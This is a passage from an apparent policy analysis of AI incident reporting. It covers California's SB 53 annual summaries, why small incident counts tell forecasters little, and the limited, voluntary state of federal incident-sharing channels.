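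Something like the first half of that already exists. The Future of Life Institute (2025) describes an agreement that lets companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI share information about vulnerabilities, threats to their models and worrying capabilities. The agreement covers only national-security and public-safety risks, and the details of how companies use it are unclear.

### What outside forecasters will get

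*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy. Most of that evidence will go to officials. Individual reports are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders will have to rely on the yearly summary.

The numbers in that summary will probably be very small, since the most widely discussed incident of 2026 did not qualify. Suppose the state receives three reports one year and six the next. Even if the underlying rate had not changed, chance alone would put at least six of the nine reports in the second year about a quarter of the time, so a forecaster could learn very little from the apparent doubling. A forecaster could learn even less from a summary with no incidents, which could reflect safe models, poor detection or a high threshold.

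Researchers also cannot apply capture-recapture to anonymised totals, because they would need at least a date and a short description of each event to tell which events also appeared in a news-based database.

The federal channels could eventually supply more useful data, because they cover near misses and incidents that never leave the company. But reporting is voluntary, and the arrangements are still at an early stage. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November bulletin, lists sharing incident information as an area for future work. GovAI observes that the public learned of the recent incidents through independent research and disclosures by AI companies, their victims and government evaluators. Unless the rules change, forecasters will probably still depend on those sources.
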